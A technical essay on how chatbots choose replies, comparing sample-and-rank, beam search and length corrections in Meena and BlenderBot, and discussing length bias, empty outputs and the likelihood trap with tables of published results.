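GenericBot beats DialoGPT on sensibleness alone. It still fails 30% of the time, because even "I don't know" can be absurd. In one printed example, GenericBot has to reply as someone who has just named Fiji as their favourite island. Asked what is nice about Fiji, it answers "I don't know", which the workers marked as not making sense.

These figures come from a static test, in which each chatbot replied to 1,477 fixed conversations of one to three turns. In a separate interactive test, workers chatted freely with each bot for 14 to 28 turns. People scored 86% on the interactive test.

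The judgements are somewhat noisy. Workers agreed 76% of the time about sensibleness and 66% about specificity. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. Averaging over more than a thousand replies removes much of this noise, but the label on any single reply is not very reliable.

### One, twenty and 400 candidates

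According to Adiwardana and Luong, the correlation between perplexity and SSA is based on eight versions of the model. It compares these versions, not replies from a single version, so it can't show whether ranking helped. A more direct test is to keep the model the same and change the number of candidates.

Adiwardana and colleagues tried 1, 20 and 400 candidates per reply in the static test. Drawing 20 candidates raised the average by about 10 points over drawing one. With 400, fewer replies made sense than with 20, and specificity improved little further.

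The gain from twenty candidates is too large to be chance. When Adiwardana and colleagues repeated the static test seven times on their best model, the average had a standard deviation of 2 points. But a drop of a point or two at 400 could be chance, and with only three settings tested, the best number might be 5 or 100.

Even so, the sweep gives some reason to doubt that a likelier reply is always better. If it were, 400 candidates should have clearly beaten twenty, since the likeliest of 400 is usually in the top 0.5% by likelihood and the likeliest of twenty is somewhere near the top 5%. Researchers later found that human ratings similarly rose and then fell as likelihood increased, and called this the likelihood trap.

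It is also surprising that sensibleness was what fell at 400. If harder selection had only made Meena more generic, its replies should have become more like GenericBot's, with specificity collapsing and sensibleness holding up fairly well. The likeliest of Meena's replies may have been on topic but muddled, and its replies about the ocean, below, support this.

The rise from one candidate to twenty needs care as well, because the two halves of the average aren't independent. A reply that doesn't make sense automatically counts as not specific. If $s$ is the share of replies that make sense and $c$ is the share of those that are also specific, then

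$$\text{specificity} = s\,c \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{SSA} = \frac{s\,(1+c)}{2}$$

Suppose that $c$, the share of sensible replies that are specific, is 70% whatever the number of candidates. If ranking raises sensibleness from 70% to 82%, specificity rises from 49% to 57%, and the average of the two rises by 10 points. The whole gain from twenty candidates could therefore have come from filtering out nonsense. Sensible replies may also have become more specific, but the evidence for that would be a rise in $c$, not a higher specificity score by itself.

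By the same formula, if specificity held level or rose slightly with 400 candidates while sensibleness fell, then $c$ must have risen. The replies that still made sense were more often specific than before, which again doesn't look like a shift toward "I don't know".

Google tested DialoGPT without its mutual-information ranking, because Microsoft hadn't released the reversed model that the ranking needs. Each DialoGPT reply was a single sample, with every token drawn from the ten most probable, while each Meena reply was the likeliest of twenty samples. If choosing among twenty adds about 10 points, part of Meena's lead over DialoGPT comes from selection rather than a better model.

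Adiwardana and colleagues took the 10 points as a reason to try other ranking functions. Google's next chatbot, LaMDA, used trained quality scorers instead of likelihood.

### Ten replies about the ocean

Adiwardana and colleagues compared sampling with beam search by printing ten replies from each to the question "Why do you like the ocean?" Some are below, with their ranks and scores.

| Rank | Sampled reply | Score | Rank | Beam search reply | Score |
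|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "The sea sounds cool and it's really satisfying to swim in." | −14.62 | 1 | "Why don't you like the ocean?" | −1.70 |
| 4 | "I dunno. It's beautiful, I guess", then a line about upbringing | −14.87 | 2 | "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." | −2.66 |
| 8 | "It's pretty and soothing." | −17.19 | 3 | "I don't like the ocean. I love it." | −2.78 |
| 10 | "The ocean is pretty cool, I suppose", then a line about fish | −17.90 | 9 | "Why don't you like the ocean? It's beautiful." | −3.26 |

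Beam search found replies that score as far more likely but are much worse. All ten are variations on two sentences. Three ask the question back with one word changed. In the other seven, the speaker denies liking the ocean and then claims to love it. The sampled replies mention snorkelling, huge waves, the smell of the sea and a degree in marine biology.

The beam search replies all name the ocean, so they aren't generic in the way "I don't know" is, and a crowd worker could well mark some of them as specific if they made sense. Adiwardana and colleagues note that contradictions within a reply, such as liking pizza but not liking it, were common in weaker versions of Meena and much rarer in the best one. But the beam search replies come from a model with the best version's perplexity of 10.2, so a search for likely replies still finds contradictions that the model rarely produces when it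 samples. Choosing the most likely of 400 candidates instead of twenty is closer to that search, which would explain why fewer replies made sense.

The ranking of the sampled replies isn't impressive either. The top reply praises the ocean for having nothing in it. The ninth is arguably the best answer of the ten, since it begins with "Because" and gives two reasons, the smell and walks on the beach. The 10-point gain is much better evidence than this one question out of thousands, but it could come from rejecting broken replies, and this list has none.

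### Scores that fit neither formula

It isn't clear whether Meena ranked replies by total or mean log-likelihood. Adiwardana and colleagues write that it selects the reply with "the highest probability", which would be the total. But according to the caption above the sampled replies, the scores are the total divided by the number of tokens.

The printed numbers don't settle how the scores were calculated. The top sampled reply scored −12.98, which is far too low for a mean log-likelihood per token. Meena has a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, so even tokens picked uniformly at random would have a mean of about −9.0. A model with a perplexity of 10.2 has a mean of −2.3 on human-written text, and its own samples should be about as easy for it to predict, if not easier.

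The scores don't look like totals either. The second sampled reply has 53 words, about discovering the ocean when young and moving to Hawaii, and scores −14.03. If that were a total, each word would have a probability of about 77% on average, which is too high to believe for a rambling personal story. The 53-word reply would also be more likely than the four-word reply "It's pretty and soothing."

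The beam search scores, on the other hand, are plausible as means, not as totals. If they were totals, the ten replies would have a combined probability of 63%, and ten random draws would miss all of them only about once in 20,000 tries. But none of them is among the ten sampled replies.

The two lists were therefore probably scored on different scales, so the gap between −1.70 and −12.98 is a poor measure of how much likelier the beam search replies are. They are almost certainly likelier, since beam search looks for likely replies. The order of the sampled list suggests some correction for length, because a 53-word reply came second and a four-word reply eighth. If Meena used the same score in conversation, it would have avoided most of the bias toward short replies, which may be another reason why ranking didn't make it dull.

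### Would a random pick do?

Later in 2020, a smaller chatbot was asked the same question about the ocean. Piji Li (2020), in *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Transformer Language Models for Open-Domain Dialogue Generation*, trained one bot on 3.4 million exchanges from Reddit and another on 4.2 million from the Chinese network Weibo. Each bot sampled 32 candidate replies in parallel, choosing every token from the 32 most probable. A candidate's score was 2 raised to its mean log-likelihood, which with base-2 logarithms is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This score ranks candidates in the same order as the mean log-likelihood.

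The Reddit bot's top reply, at 0.32, was about not knowing how to feel because "my mouth is full of seaweed". "Is a lake good?" came last, at 0.10. Several sensible but plain remarks about liking the ocean or the water ranked in between. In natural logarithms, the top and bottom scores are means of about −1.1 and −2.3, within the range one would expect from sampled replies and far from Meena's −13. Asked about the meaning of life, the bot gave its highest score to "life is the meaning of death" and a much lower one to a suggestion to look it up on Google.

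Piji Li observed that even low-scoring candidates were somewhat relevant to the message, and that choosing one at random might work just as well. This is weak evidence against ranking because it rests on reading a few lists of examples, without human ratings or a comparison between random and top-ranked replies. Meena's sweep included that comparison, since a single draw is a random pick, and the difference was about 10 points.

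The two could both be right about their own systems. The more likely explanation is that the smaller bots' scores were a poor measure of reply quality, and a model that gives its best score to the seaweed remark won't gain much from ranking. Another possibility is that restricting every draw to 32 tokens already removes many of the absurd words that ranking would otherwise catch, so ranking may help less. But Meena's later settings restricted draws in a similar way, to 40 tokens, and Adiwardana and colleagues report the benefit of twenty candidates for those settings too.

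### From 72% to 79%

With twenty candidates at a temperature of 0.88, Meena scored 72% in free conversation. Adiwardana and colleagues then sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at a temperature of 1.0, still with twenty candidates, and the score rose to 74%. Adding a rule against repeating earlier turns raised it to 79%. Mitsuku and Cleverbot, the best of the rival chatbots, each scored 56%.

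The 2-point gain from the new sampling is close to the noise, since repeated interactive tests of one model had a standard deviation of 1 point, but the static test showed the same gain. The last 5 points can't be credited entirely to the repetition rule, because the final version also had a classifier that removed candidates it flagged as sensitive or toxic, and no test separated the two. Ranking twenty candidates instead of sending a single draw added about 10 points in the static test, more than either of these changes.

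The 72% version of Meena partly repeated an earlier turn in about a third of its conversations, usually towards the end. In one of the worst cases, it said five times that it would love to go to Japan. Two of those replies came after the user accused it of lying, and another came after the user asked "where else?"

Ranking by likelihood doesn't prevent this repetition, because the model predicts each reply from the conversation so far. Once a sentence has appeared there, the model can predict a copy of it almost word for word, and each further copy strengthens the pattern. A copy scores well on both total and mean likelihood because its probability isn't split among many possible wordings, as a new reply's is. *RANKGEN* (Krishna, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found that newer models also often gave high probability to text that was repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant to what came before. *DiffSampling*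 (2025) still lists repetition among the drawbacks of always choosing the most probable token.

Selecting the likeliest candidate can make a system repeat itself much more often. Suppose each draw has a 5% chance of repeating an earlier turn, and a copy outranks everything else. A system that draws one candidate will repeat itself 5% of the time, while one that draws twenty will do so 64% of the time, because it sends a copy whenever at least one turns up. The mutual-information score wouldn't help much, since a sentence already in the conversation is much more likely with the conversation than without it.

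Adiwardana and colleagues didn't count repetitions when Meena drew only one sample per reply, so how much of the repetition came from ranking is unknown. Their sweep couldn't have revealed the problem either, because it used conversations of at most three turns and the repetitions came late in much longer ones. The 10-point gain may therefore overstate how much ranking helped in longer conversations.

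Google's rule, which is separate from the likelihood score, deletes any candidate that shares a long sequence of words with an earlier turn. Adiwardana and colleagues judged that this dealt with most of the repetition, but shorter repetitions remained. They printed ten randomly chosen conversations with the final version. In one, Meena says three times that it has always wanted to visit California. In another, about fishing, five replies in a row begin with "Cool!" Each of those replies goes on to ask a question about fish or fishing, so a crowd worker who judged them one at a time could have marked them all as specific.

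## BlenderBot: reply length and beam search

Later in 2020, Roller and colleagues at Facebook argued that beam search could produce good conversation with the right settings, above all a minimum reply length. They disputed the view that beam search is inferior to sampling, which the beam search replies about the ocean seem to support.

The chatbot BlenderBot came in three sizes, and the comparisons of search methods used the one with 2.7 billion parameters, about the size of Meena. BlenderBot was trained first on 1.5 billion Reddit comments, then on smaller sets of conversations in which crowd workers showed personality, knowledge and empathy.

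### Beam search and sampling in one model

To compare many settings cheaply, Roller and colleagues let each version of the bot talk to itself. Evaluators then read two complete conversations side by side and chose the speaker they would prefer for a long conversation. Each comparison had about 140 trials. The reference version used a beam search that kept ten partial replies, with a minimum length of 20 tokens and a ban on repeated sequences.

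| Alternative | Preferred the alternative | Preferred the reference version |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 45% | 55% |
| Beam search keeping 30 partial replies | 42% | 58% |
| Sample-and-rank, 20 candidates | 52% | 48% |
| One top-k sample, from the 40 likeliest tokens | 50% | 50% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. With 140 trials, a result of 52% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 60%, so the test could easily have missed a moderate preference in either direction. The results are decent evidence against a large advantage for sampling, but weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

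Ranking twenty samples was preferred 52% of the time against the same opponent, barely more than the 50% for sending a single sample. This gain is much smaller than Meena's 10 points, although Meena's judges rated sense and specificity, not which chatbot they would rather talk to.

### A minimum length and a ban on repeats

The minimum length works by forbidding the end token until a reply has reached the required number of tokens, so the search has to extend any shorter reply with a different token.

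A fixed minimum makes even a simple "yes" long, so Roller and colleagues also tried setting the minimum separately for each reply. They trained a classifier on human conversations to predict which of four length classes the next turn would fall into, from under 10 tokens to over 30, and used the predicted class to set the minimum. This allows short replies where they seem natural, but requires another model.

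The ban on repeats discards any partial reply that reuses a sequence of three tokens. It can apply to sequences from the same reply, from earlier turns by either speaker, or both.

| Rule added to beam search | Preferred with the rule | Preferred without it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 5 tokens | 52% | 48% |
| Minimum of 10 | 68% | 32% |
| Minimum of 20 | 83% | 17% |
| Minimum of 40 | 82% | 18% |
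| Predicted minimum of 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 69% | 31% |
| Predicted minimum of 10, 20, 30 or 40 | 81% | 19% |
| No repeats from earlier turns | 50% | 50% |
| No repeats within the reply | 54% | 46% |
| Neither kind of repeat | 59% | 41% |

Every length rule except the minimum length of 5 made a significant difference (p < 0.01). None of the bans on repeats did, though 59% of 140 trials is close to the threshold for significance.

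Requiring longer replies also helped when people talked to the bot. Crowd workers held 100 conversations with each version, and evaluators compared these with published conversations. They found BlenderBot more engaging than Meena 50% of the time without a minimum reply length and 75% of the time with a minimum of 20 tokens. Against conversations between two people, they found BlenderBot more engaging 21% of the time without the minimum and 49% with it. The 2021 version of the study by Roller and colleagues repeated the test with Microsoft's DialoGPT. The minimum raised its result against people from 24% to 34%, but didn't make up for the model's other weaknesses.

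Roller and colleagues concluded that short replies seem dull or uninterested, while overly long ones seem to waffle and ignore the other speaker. Their results support the claim about short replies much better than the claim about long ones. Against the version with no minimum length, a minimum of 40 tokens did about as well as a minimum of 20. They didn't compare the two minimums directly.

With a minimum length of 20 tokens, the average reply grew from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, compared with 18.0 for people talking to each other. An average so close to the minimum means that the search usually ended the reply almost as soon as it could. The minimum blocked short replies but did not raise the scores of longer ones.

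### Why a wider search finds shorter replies

Each added token lowers a reply's total likelihood, and the end token is an option at every step, so a long reply has to compete with every shorter version of itself.

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, compare this to a budget. In one example, the correct translation is a sentence about British women winning Olympic gold in rowing. The model gives the empty translation, which is just the end token, a log-probability of −10.1, or about 1 in 24,000. Any translation whose total falls below −10.1 is less likely than the empty one, and the correct translation falls below it by its third token.

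A greedy search does not find the empty translation, because the end token ranks only 622nd among the possible first tokens. A beam search that keeps ten partial translations discards it too. A beam search that keeps 1,000 retains it, and it eventually ranks first because the total scores of the other translations fall as they grow longer. In Murray and Chiang's Russian–English system, widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 cut the average output from 90% of the reference length to 31%, and 37.3% of the translations were empty.

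Conversation models have the same problem. *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning* (Sountsov and Sarawagi, 2016) describes a model that Google deployed to suggest chat replies. The model favored short replies even after training on billions of examples, and a wider beam sometimes made it less accurate.

They trace the bias to the way such models learn. Suppose a message has a correct reply $y^+$ of $\ell$ tokens and an incorrect reply $y^-$ of one token. The difference between their totals is

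$$\underbrace{\log p(y^+_1 \mid x) - \log p(y^-_1 \mid x)}_{\text{advantage at the first token}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{t=2}^{\ell} \log p(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_1, \dots, y^+_{t-1})}_{\text{cost of the remaining tokens}}$$

Training rewards a larger advantage for the correct first token, with diminishing returns once that token is well ahead, but it never compares the two complete replies. If the correct first token is $e^2$, or 7.4, times as likely as the wrong one, its advantage in log-probability is 2. Three more tokens with a probability of 50% each lower the correct reply's log-probability by 2.08, which is enough to put the wrong reply first. A question such as "How are you?" has many good answers, so the later tokens in a reply are bound to be uncertain.

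Sountsov and Sarawagi tested this on artificial data in which the most common sequence was long, with a frequency of 54%, and the only short sequence had a frequency of 40%. A perfect model would rank the long one first, but a model trained with a moderate penalty on large parameters, a common precaution, failed to do so for sequences of more than two tokens. So a model can overrate a short reply even when it isn't the most common one, unlike in the "Nice!" example, where the short reply was the most common.

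In *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, Riley and Chiang (2022) found that length bias grows as a task becomes more open-ended. They trained translation models on source sentences cut to between 0% and 100% of their length. When the models saw less of the source, greedy search produced outputs that were far too long, wide beams produced outputs that were far too short, and repetition increased. Random samples from the same models had roughly the right length and didn't loop. Conversation is one of the more open-ended tasks, which may be why a length rule made so much difference to BlenderBot's beam search.

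### When the likeliest translation is empty

Even a wide beam search can miss the most likely output. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) describe a search that always finds it. Adding tokens only lowers a translation's probability, so the search can drop any partial translation as soon as it scores below the best complete one found so far. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German.

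| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Missed the likeliest translation | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search keeping 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most likely translation under the model was an empty one. This was almost always true for sentences of more than 40 tokens. Beam search translated well only because it usually failed to find the most likely output, and Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors". A stronger model still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of the sentences.

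In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran the same kind of search on larger language models, with 1,000 instructions as prompts. With LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, the most likely response was empty for 70.7% of the prompts. The rate was much lower for two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, at 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco. The prompts for which these two still gave an empty response the highest probability were mostly open-ended.

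Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfect model could behave like this. If a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and a small fraction of training examples contain one of ten faulty texts instead, each good abstract has a probability of about $2^{-100}$. A faulty text is then more likely than any good abstract unless the fraction of faulty examples is below $7.9 \times 10^{-30}$, which is far less than one in a trillion. Above that threshold, an exact search for the most likely text would always return a faulty one, even though random samples would almost never include one.

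Label smoothing, a training method that reserves a little probability for every token at every step, may cause some of the empty translations. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) reports that they became much rarer without it. If 10% is spread over 32,000 tokens, the end token gets a probability of about 1 in 320,000 even where stopping makes no sense. That is a log-probability of −12.7, and the total for a long sentence can easily be lower. But Riley and Chiang trained their main models without label smoothing and still found a strong length bias, so it can't be the whole explanation.

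### Three repairs

The usual way to correct for length is to rank replies by their mean log-likelihood per token, or to divide the total log-likelihood by a power of the length, as vLLM can. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives powers between 0.6 and 1.0. Another way is to add a fixed bonus for each token, as Li and colleagues did for their mutual-information score. A third is to set a minimum length, as BlenderBot does.

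The Lisbon replies show what these have in common. The existing candidates are A ("Nice!"), B ("That sounds like so much fun!") and C (the question about custard tarts), and we can add two longer ones, D and E. D is "That sounds like so much fun! I hope you had a great time." It has 16 tokens and an assumed total of −8.8. E is B said twice. Copies are easy to predict, so we can assume that each of the seven extra tokens lowers the total by only 0.1, which gives E 15 tokens and a total of −5.5.

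| Rule | Best of A to C | Best of A to D | Best of A to E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | A | A | A |
| Mean | B | D | E |
| Total plus 1 per token | B | D | E |
| Highest total with at least 10 tokens | C | D | E |

All three repairs reject "Nice!" and select the reply that repeats itself. Predictable padding raises the mean, as it did in reply C, and with a bonus of 1 per token, any token with a probability above $e^{-1}$, or 37%, raises the score. A loop of predictable words can therefore keep raising both scores indefinitely. The minimum length doesn't reward extra length in this way, but repetition lets a reply reach it with little loss of likelihood.

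It makes sense to combine a length rule with a ban on repeated sequences because the ban removes E, leaving D. None of these rules favors the question about custard tarts over a longer generic reply, and BlenderBot's conversations suggest that this matters in practice. In 100 conversations, it used "That sounds like" 36 times and "Do you have" 110 times. People used these phrases 0 and 6 times, respectively, in the same number of turns.

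In translation, where the right length is usually close to the reference's, the first two repairs work about equally well. The table shows Murray and Chiang's BLEU scores for Russian–English.

| Partial translations kept | No correction | Divided by length | Bonus per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 26.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 25.3 | 25.7 |

Division was slightly better for German–English. It also needs no tuning, whereas the best bonus varied from 0.35 to 1.20 between language pairs at the same beam size. The bonus would be harder to tune for a chatbot, since a good reply may be three words or thirty, depending on the message.

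Neither dividing by length nor setting a minimum length makes the score a reliable guide to quality. On a subset of their sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne combined exact search with division by length. The translations were about the right length, but their BLEU score was 36.4, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search with no correction. They also tried a minimum of a quarter of the source length, and many translations were barely longer than that, much as BlenderBot's replies stopped just after 20 tokens.

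Yoshida and colleagues point out that dividing by length can't help with faulty outputs of normal length, such as copies of the input. They got better results by comparing only outputs of exactly the same length. For a translation model and a story model, the most likely output of a given length was nearly always fluent, provided the length allowed a complete sentence. The search takes so much computation that they tested only lengths up to 12 tokens, and fluent replies don't necessarily make interesting conversation.

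### The same score with different candidates

Google's and Facebook's findings can be reconciled because their beam searches chose from different candidates. Meena's developers compared sampling with a beam search that could return any reply, while the beam search that matched sampling at Facebook could return only replies of at least 20 tokens without repeated sequences. Ranking by the same likelihood score can produce a dull conversation or an engaging one, depending on which candidates are allowed. BlenderBot rose from 21% to 49% against human conversations without new training or a new measure of quality. Sampling also restricts the candidates, since twenty random draws are unlikely to include the odd replies at the top of the ranking.

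An earlier experiment had hinted at this. Kulikov, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, tested three search methods on one small dialogue model, with about 50 human conversations for each. One was a beam search that kept five partial replies, and in a printed example 12 of its 15 candidates began with "do you like animals". Another ran 15 such searches at once and kept each from repeating partial replies the others had explored, which gave more varied candidates. With all three methods, the system sent the most likely reply it had found.

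| Search | Average log-likelihood of replies | Rating, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −9.66 | 2.30 |
| Beam search | −7.26 | 2.70 |
| 15 separate beam searches | −5.95 | 2.67 |
| People | −42.95 | 3.37 |

The ratings are adjusted for how harsh each judge was, and each has an uncertainty of about 0.25. Beam search probably beat greedy search, though the gap is only slightly larger than its uncertainty. Finding even more likely replies did not improve the ratings further, and human replies, to which the model assigned extremely low probability, were rated highest by far. Picking the most likely candidate also removed most of the extra variety, leaving the final replies about as varied as before.

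*On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) reports the most favorable result for beam search. Five raters scored single replies from DialoGPT on an eight-point scale, with 200 examples per method. A beam search designed to keep its candidates different scored 4.69, greedy search 4.66 and ordinary beam search about 4.5. Top-k sampling scored 4.23 and unrestricted sampling 3.33. Only three of the other seven methods were significantly worse than the best. The study did not test sample-and-rank, because the sampled replies were used without ranking. Raters also saw one reply at a time, so they couldn't notice a bot that uses the same phrases in every conversation. For story writing, the order reversed, and ordinary beam search got stuck repeating text about nine times out of ten.

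Beam search may be better suited to replies that have to be accurate. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (2021), chatbots looked up documents before answering, and beam search gave the greatest word overlap with the reference replies. Top-k sampling and broader random sampling did worse, apparently because the chatbots made more things up. Banning phrases from earlier turns, which is harmless in small talk, lowered the scores here, probably because it stopped the bot from naming the subject under discussion.

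*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers of conversational systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of generation methods, still considers it suitable for translation and summarization, where output length is fairly predictable, but less so for dialogue. Neither reports a new experiment on chat, so the best direct comparisons still come from models much weaker than today's assistants. The length problem has probably eased since then, as suggested by the drop in empty responses from 70.7% in LLaMA to 7.7% in Guanaco.

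## Human ratings at every level of likelihood

The comparisons of Meena and BlenderBot show which systems people liked, but not how people's ratings of a text vary with its likelihood. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured this directly in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. Ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, a pattern they named the likelihood trap.

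### A hundred continuations

The experiment used the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Each prompt was the first 20 words of a web text, usually a news article, and the model continued it with exactly 30 tokens. Zhang and colleagues chose 100 continuations that covered a wide range of likelihoods. Crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Of the 550 workers who applied, 146 passed a qualifying test and joined the rating pool.

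The average rating rose until the total log-likelihood reached −58.09, then declined. At 30 tokens, that is a mean of −1.94 per token, or a perplexity of 6.9. The table shows some of the printed examples for two prompts. One complains that a company has changed its phone menu to push callers toward email, and the other reports on the Atlanta Falcons football team.

| Prompt | Continuation | Kind | Log-likelihood |
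|---|---|---|---|
| Phone menu | "answer from a female", then garbled names and letters | Nonsense | −229 |
| Phone menu | "message or call on line", then a guess at the company's motive | Reasonable | −86 |
| Phone menu | "link to a phone number here", then the prompt again | Repetition | −23 |
| Falcons | "team afloat", then a comparison with the 2010 team | Reasonable | −74 |
| Falcons | "team in the thick of the NFC South race", then most of the prompt again | Repetition | −14 |

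The tokens in the repetitive Falcons text have an average probability of about 63%, compared with 8.5% in the reasonable text. Copying the prompt makes text predictable, as it did when Meena repeated earlier turns.

Every continuation has 30 tokens, so total and mean log-likelihood rank them in the same order, and none can score well by being short. The likelihood trap is therefore a separate problem from the length bias that BlenderBot's minimum length corrected.

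The exact turning point is much less certain than the general shape of the curve, which is based on about 20 points, each an average of five continuations. The raters also often disagreed. When five of them judged the same texts, their agreement about which of two was better was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The published version of the study (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) omits the figure of −58.09 but keeps the curve and a warning against selecting text that is "too likely".

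Most of the prompts weren't conversations, either. A news article that starts over after one sentence is plainly broken, but "Nice!" is a very likely and acceptable reply to the Lisbon message. Ratings of chat replies might therefore fall later or more gently as likelihood rises.

### What the turning point means for ranking

Fewer than 0.5% of the samples plotted for a single prompt lay beyond the turning point. Under the selection formula given earlier, the likeliest of 20 samples would land there at most about 9.5% of the time, and the likeliest of 400 up to about 87% of the time. More candidates could hurt a system like Meena in this way. Meena's replies made less sense with 400 candidates than with 20, but it was a different model writing a different kind of text, so the plot doesn't prove that this was the cause.

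The contrast between 9.5% and 87% also overstates the danger, because the likeliest of 400 would usually be only slightly past the turning point, where ratings have hardly begun to fall. If the log-likelihoods of the samples follow a bell curve with exactly 0.5% beyond the turning point, the likeliest of 400 typically lies about a third of a standard deviation past it, while the likeliest of 20 typically falls three quarters of a standard deviation short. On that prompt, 400 candidates might do just as well as 20.

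Other prompts could be much worse. Zhang and colleagues found some for which nearly half of the samples were likelier than the −58.09 cutoff, so the likeliest of 20 would almost always be above it too. One such prompt among the 48 in the study would alone raise the average share to about 1%, so the figure of 0.5% can't hold for the whole set. But a predictable prompt also makes good continuations likelier, and they noted that the cutoff left only the lower-quality samples for these prompts. The turning point probably varies by prompt, so it is hard for a chatbot to avoid the trap with one fixed limit.

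### Loops that become more probable

Zhang and colleagues did not investigate what causes the trap. Other work suggests several explanations, and more than one may be right.

Repetition is the most visible problem with high-likelihood text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text DeGeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) had GPT-2 score a text made of "I don't know." repeated many times. Each copy made the next one more probable, so a loop gets harder to leave the longer it runs. The same happened with the vast majority of phrases they tried, including long ones and randomly generated ones.

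They also generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods, using the same size of GPT-2 as Zhang and colleagues. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. The last column below shows each perplexity as a total for 30 tokens, so that it can be compared with the turning point at −58.

| Text | Perplexity | Repetitive | Equivalent total for 30 tokens |
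|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 22.73 | 0.22% | −94 |
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% | −75 |
| Top-k sampling, 40 tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% | −58 |
| The same at temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | −37 |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% | −12 |
| Beam search keeping 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | −12 |

Loops are rare up to the turning point and common well beyond it. The conversion is rough, because a loop has more room to develop in 200 tokens than in 30, but it suggests that repetition explains much of the fall in ratings. The human text is at −75, close to the two reasonable continuations in the earlier table.

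Holtzman and colleagues did not think beam search had missed good text that was even likelier than the loops, at least not text like people's own, because human writing has a far lower average probability per token than beam search output. They suggested that people avoid stating the obvious, and so avoid making every word predictable. For this reason they doubted that larger models trained the same way would solve the problem.

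Many human word choices are still improbable under newer models. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 18% of the tokens in human writing were not among the ten most probable, averaged over five open models. In a separate test on three GPT-2 models, this was true of 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of". "Custard" in the Lisbon question is a content word of this kind.

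### Small mistakes at the top of the ranking

Model errors could produce the trap even without loops. Training strongly rewards a model for giving real text a high probability but barely penalizes it for giving some probability to bad text. Suppose GPT-2 wrongly gives one worthless continuation a probability of 1% and reduces all the others proportionally. Each good continuation then loses only 0.01 from its log-likelihood, so the error hardly affects training. But the worthless continuation has a total log-likelihood of −4.6, so it outranks every continuation near −58.

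Ranking 400 draws by likelihood would select this text about 98% of the time, unless the draws included something even more likely. The empty translations that Stahlberg and Byrne found with exact search may be errors of the same kind.

If so, cleaner training data should help. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier translation work by Ott and colleagues, who blamed poor examples in the data and avoided the trap by training on a much smaller, carefully checked set. Zhang and colleagues considered this infeasible for the enormous datasets used to train large language models.

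### The likeliest sequence and a typical one

Even a model without errors can give its highest probability to a text that people almost never write. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, because heads is the more likely result of every toss. But that sequence comes up only about once in 37,600 attempts.

| Tails in 100 tosses | Probability of one such sequence | Number of such sequences | Combined probability |
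|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | 1 | 0.0027% |
| 5 | $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ | 75 million | 3.4% |
| 10 | $7.6 \times 10^{-15}$ | 17 trillion | 13.2% |

All heads is 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with ten tails, but there are 17 trillion sequences with ten tails. About 94% of attempts give between 5 and 15 tails. *typicality addendum*, a 2020 blog post, explains that this feels wrong because people tend to think about the number of heads and forget that each order of heads and tails is a different sequence.

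Ranking by likelihood moves the result away from what is typical. Suppose someone uses the coin to produce 20 sequences of 100 tosses and keeps the most likely one, which is the one with the fewest tails. That sequence will usually have about five tails. With 400 sequences, it will have about two.

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, apply this idea to text. They measure the information in a text $y$ as $-\log q(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the model's probability for it. The average over random samples is the entropy of the model:

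$$H(q) = -\sum_{y} q(y)\log q(y)$$

For the coin, the entropy is 32.5, while a sequence of all heads contains only 10.5 units of information. Meister and colleagues propose that text seems human when its information is close to the entropy. Much more information makes text hard to follow, and much less makes it dull.

To test this, they collected ratings of stories from one model, news summaries from another, and texts written by people. They estimated the entropy for each prompt from 100 random samples. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy received higher ratings than texts outside that range (p < 0.001). For stories, they also found a turning point like the one in the 2020 study.

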